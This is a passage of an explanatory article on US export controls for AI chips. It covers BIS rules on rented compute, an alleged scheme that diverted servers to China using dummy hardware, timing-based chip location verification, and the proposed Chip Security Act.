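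BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which are networked to share work and data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, BIS counts 15.8 million, which is above it. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

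A Chinese company could apparently still rent 500 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. It would struggle to train one large model across them, because chips training a model together exchange data constantly, but it could use them to answer separate users' questions. There is also a "commercial recommender" exception, presumably for systems that suggest products or videos.

Operators that already served such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements are contestable, so some operators may challenge those claims.

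The control depends on operators finding out who their customers really are. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. But a Chinese firm could use a front company in Dubai to rent chips as easily as to buy them.

### Thousands of dummy servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The server maker is not a defendant and the indictment doesn't name it, but it is widely believed to be Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

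The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the allegations. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The server maker shipped them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

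The server maker had a compliance team whose job was to prevent this. Prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives gave it false documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user. When the team audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly stocked a warehouse with dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. They allegedly staged thousands of dummies and reused some of them for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that visit by using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached to the dummies and their boxes.

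Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no court has yet decided whether Liaw and Chang took part. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

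If the allegations are true, the paperwork failed because people on both sides of the sale were working together. An end-user statement is useful when the seller's staff want to know whether it is true. Here a senior executive allegedly helped to arrange the false statement, and the compliance team had no independent source to check it against. Inspectors did visit, but they couldn't tell from serial-number stickers whether a box contained a working server. They could have switched on a random selection and had the GPUs sign a fresh challenge, as in remote attestation. A replica without a working GPU would have failed this test immediately.

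Officials are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, diverted NVIDIA chips to China. Bloomberg's reporting, cited by Epoch AI, suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask NVIDIA for sales records until May 2025, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. By then a dishonest buyer would have had plenty of time to move its chips. According to ABC News, Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November 2026, following scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

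### Measuring distance with a network signal

Location verification would let officials check where a chip is without visiting it. The method that has attracted the most interest relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip should be in Johor, about 300 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a direct round trip of 600 kilometres would take 3 milliseconds. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the reply might take 6 milliseconds. A signal could cover 1,200 kilometres of fibre in that time, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light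 in a vacuum, the limit would be 900 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there.

Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds about 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so a result is often uncertain by hundreds of kilometres. That is precise enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, but it may not rule out a move from Hanoi into China, because the border is less than 150 kilometres away. Even a landmark in Hanoi would need to receive a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip was still in the city.

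If the time the chip takes to sign varies between 5 and 10 milliseconds, that also adds as much as 500 kilometres of uncertainty. Designers could reduce the uncertainty by having the chip send a short answer at once and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that locating a chip by timing is much less precise than using GPS but harder to fake. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is also a poor choice for machines inside a data centre.

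An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. If the operator moved the chip to Shenzhen and left a computer in Johor to receive the challenge, that computer would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for an answer, which would add at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. But if someone extracted the chip's signing key and copied it to the computer in Johor, that computer could answer without the delay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies already use timed signals to check where data is stored, and that the difficulty is knowing whether the replies are genuine.

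A prompt reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, as long as its key is safe. A late reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has moved, since the network may have been busy. A missing reply is suspicious because a smuggler could keep the chip offline, but machines in storage or under repair don't reply either. If 1% of a million exported chips failed to reply in a month for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 chips to ask about. BIS would struggle with that number, because it has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

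### Signals, inspections and promises

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares ways of verifying a chip's location by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It rates timed signals and physical inspections as the most feasible. CSET recommends using signals to check every chip and inspectors to follow up suspicious cases. Signals become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows.

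CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. It calls the cost feasible but non-trivial. IAPS had estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The difference may partly reflect the cost of running a secure system for a whole industry and investigating its alarms.

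Someone also has to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be. If owners had to report their own missing chips, a smuggler could simply not report. CSET therefore wants a single body to track each chip, however often it changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as NVIDIA reporting on its own customers.

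Governments can also track shipments instead of individual chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion.

The weaknesses in the table are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What a good result shows | How a dishonest company could defeat it |
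|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | Something holding the chip's key is within a certain distance of the landmark | Copy the key. Keeping the chip offline avoids the check but raises suspicion |
| On-site inspection | The machines that inspectors tested were there that day | Learn the date, then borrow machines or stage replicas |
| Company attestation | Someone at the company has accepted responsibility for the claim | Lie, or rely on staff who lie |
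| Tracker in a shipment | Where the crate went | Find the device, or repack the goods |

None of these methods identifies who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. To identify the user, officials still depend on operators' customer records.

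### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. It is part of the House's annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The text of the defence bill is dated 8 December 2026, and Bloomberg reported that day that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, with support from both parties.

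The details below come from the version offered to the House in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and negotiators may have changed them since. Under that version, the commerce secretary could accept any of these "chip security mechanisms", and could require different ones for different regions and companies:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
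- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that the secretary considers reliable
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server
- other methods that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern

An American company could use the attestation option only if it verifiably certified that it kept secure and continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. This condition suits a large cloud company that owns its data centres, but should exclude a server maker whose products have gone to someone else's warehouse.

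The audit option is weaker. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" visits needn't be a surprise, so a company could move incriminating items before the auditors arrived. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the objection is good, and the alleged use of dummy servers supports it. The secretary could fix the problem by requiring visits at short notice in the regulations.

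The secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress on the possible mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. Some methods could be ready sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar describes a range of methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

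The June version is also looser than the one a House committee passed in March. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, whereas under the June version the rule "may" include this duty. The secretary could keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but would not have to. Without the reporting duty and the register, an investigator might never learn of a late or missing reply.

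The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad. Chips that are already overseas would apparently need a mechanism only if they changed hands or moved to another country.

### Would buyers trust a chip that can be located?

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA, a member of the association, may have taken a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the tracking. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is limited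 evidence because he has an interest in the bill. But the basic technique is old and simple, so the association's doubts are more convincing if they are about security and scale than if they are about whether a chip can respond to a timed signal.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive government systems are, or even disable them, because companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. The centre also worried about a clause in the Senate bill that ordered a study of ways to modify how chips function. The House's June version omits that clause, but a flaw in the code that answers signals would still be a risk. The risk is smaller if the code can only sign replies and outside experts can read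 it.

Supporters answer that the bill rules out the most alarming features. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the text. The June version says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. It also doesn't direct the secretary to require hardware changes. A company could still add such a feature voluntarily, and a later Congress could still require one.

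Foreign buyers have reason to notice the difference. China's internet regulator cited proposals for location tracking when it questioned NVIDIA about the H20. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing has since criticised the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill. Buyers in friendlier countries may accept a timed signal that reveals only a rough location, but worry that a later firmware update will add more intrusive functions. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

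Some of this distrust is avoidable. A buyer could choose inspections instead of signals if the secretary allowed it, and an independent laboratory could confirm that the firmware sends only signed replies. An operator that didn't want the U.S. government to have a list of its machines might still object to both measures.

How many customers would leave depends on what else they could buy. Few can do without NVIDIA's chips today, but more could if Chinese accelerators became competitive. Under the June version, the commerce secretary would assess foreign AI chips every year. The secretary could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.
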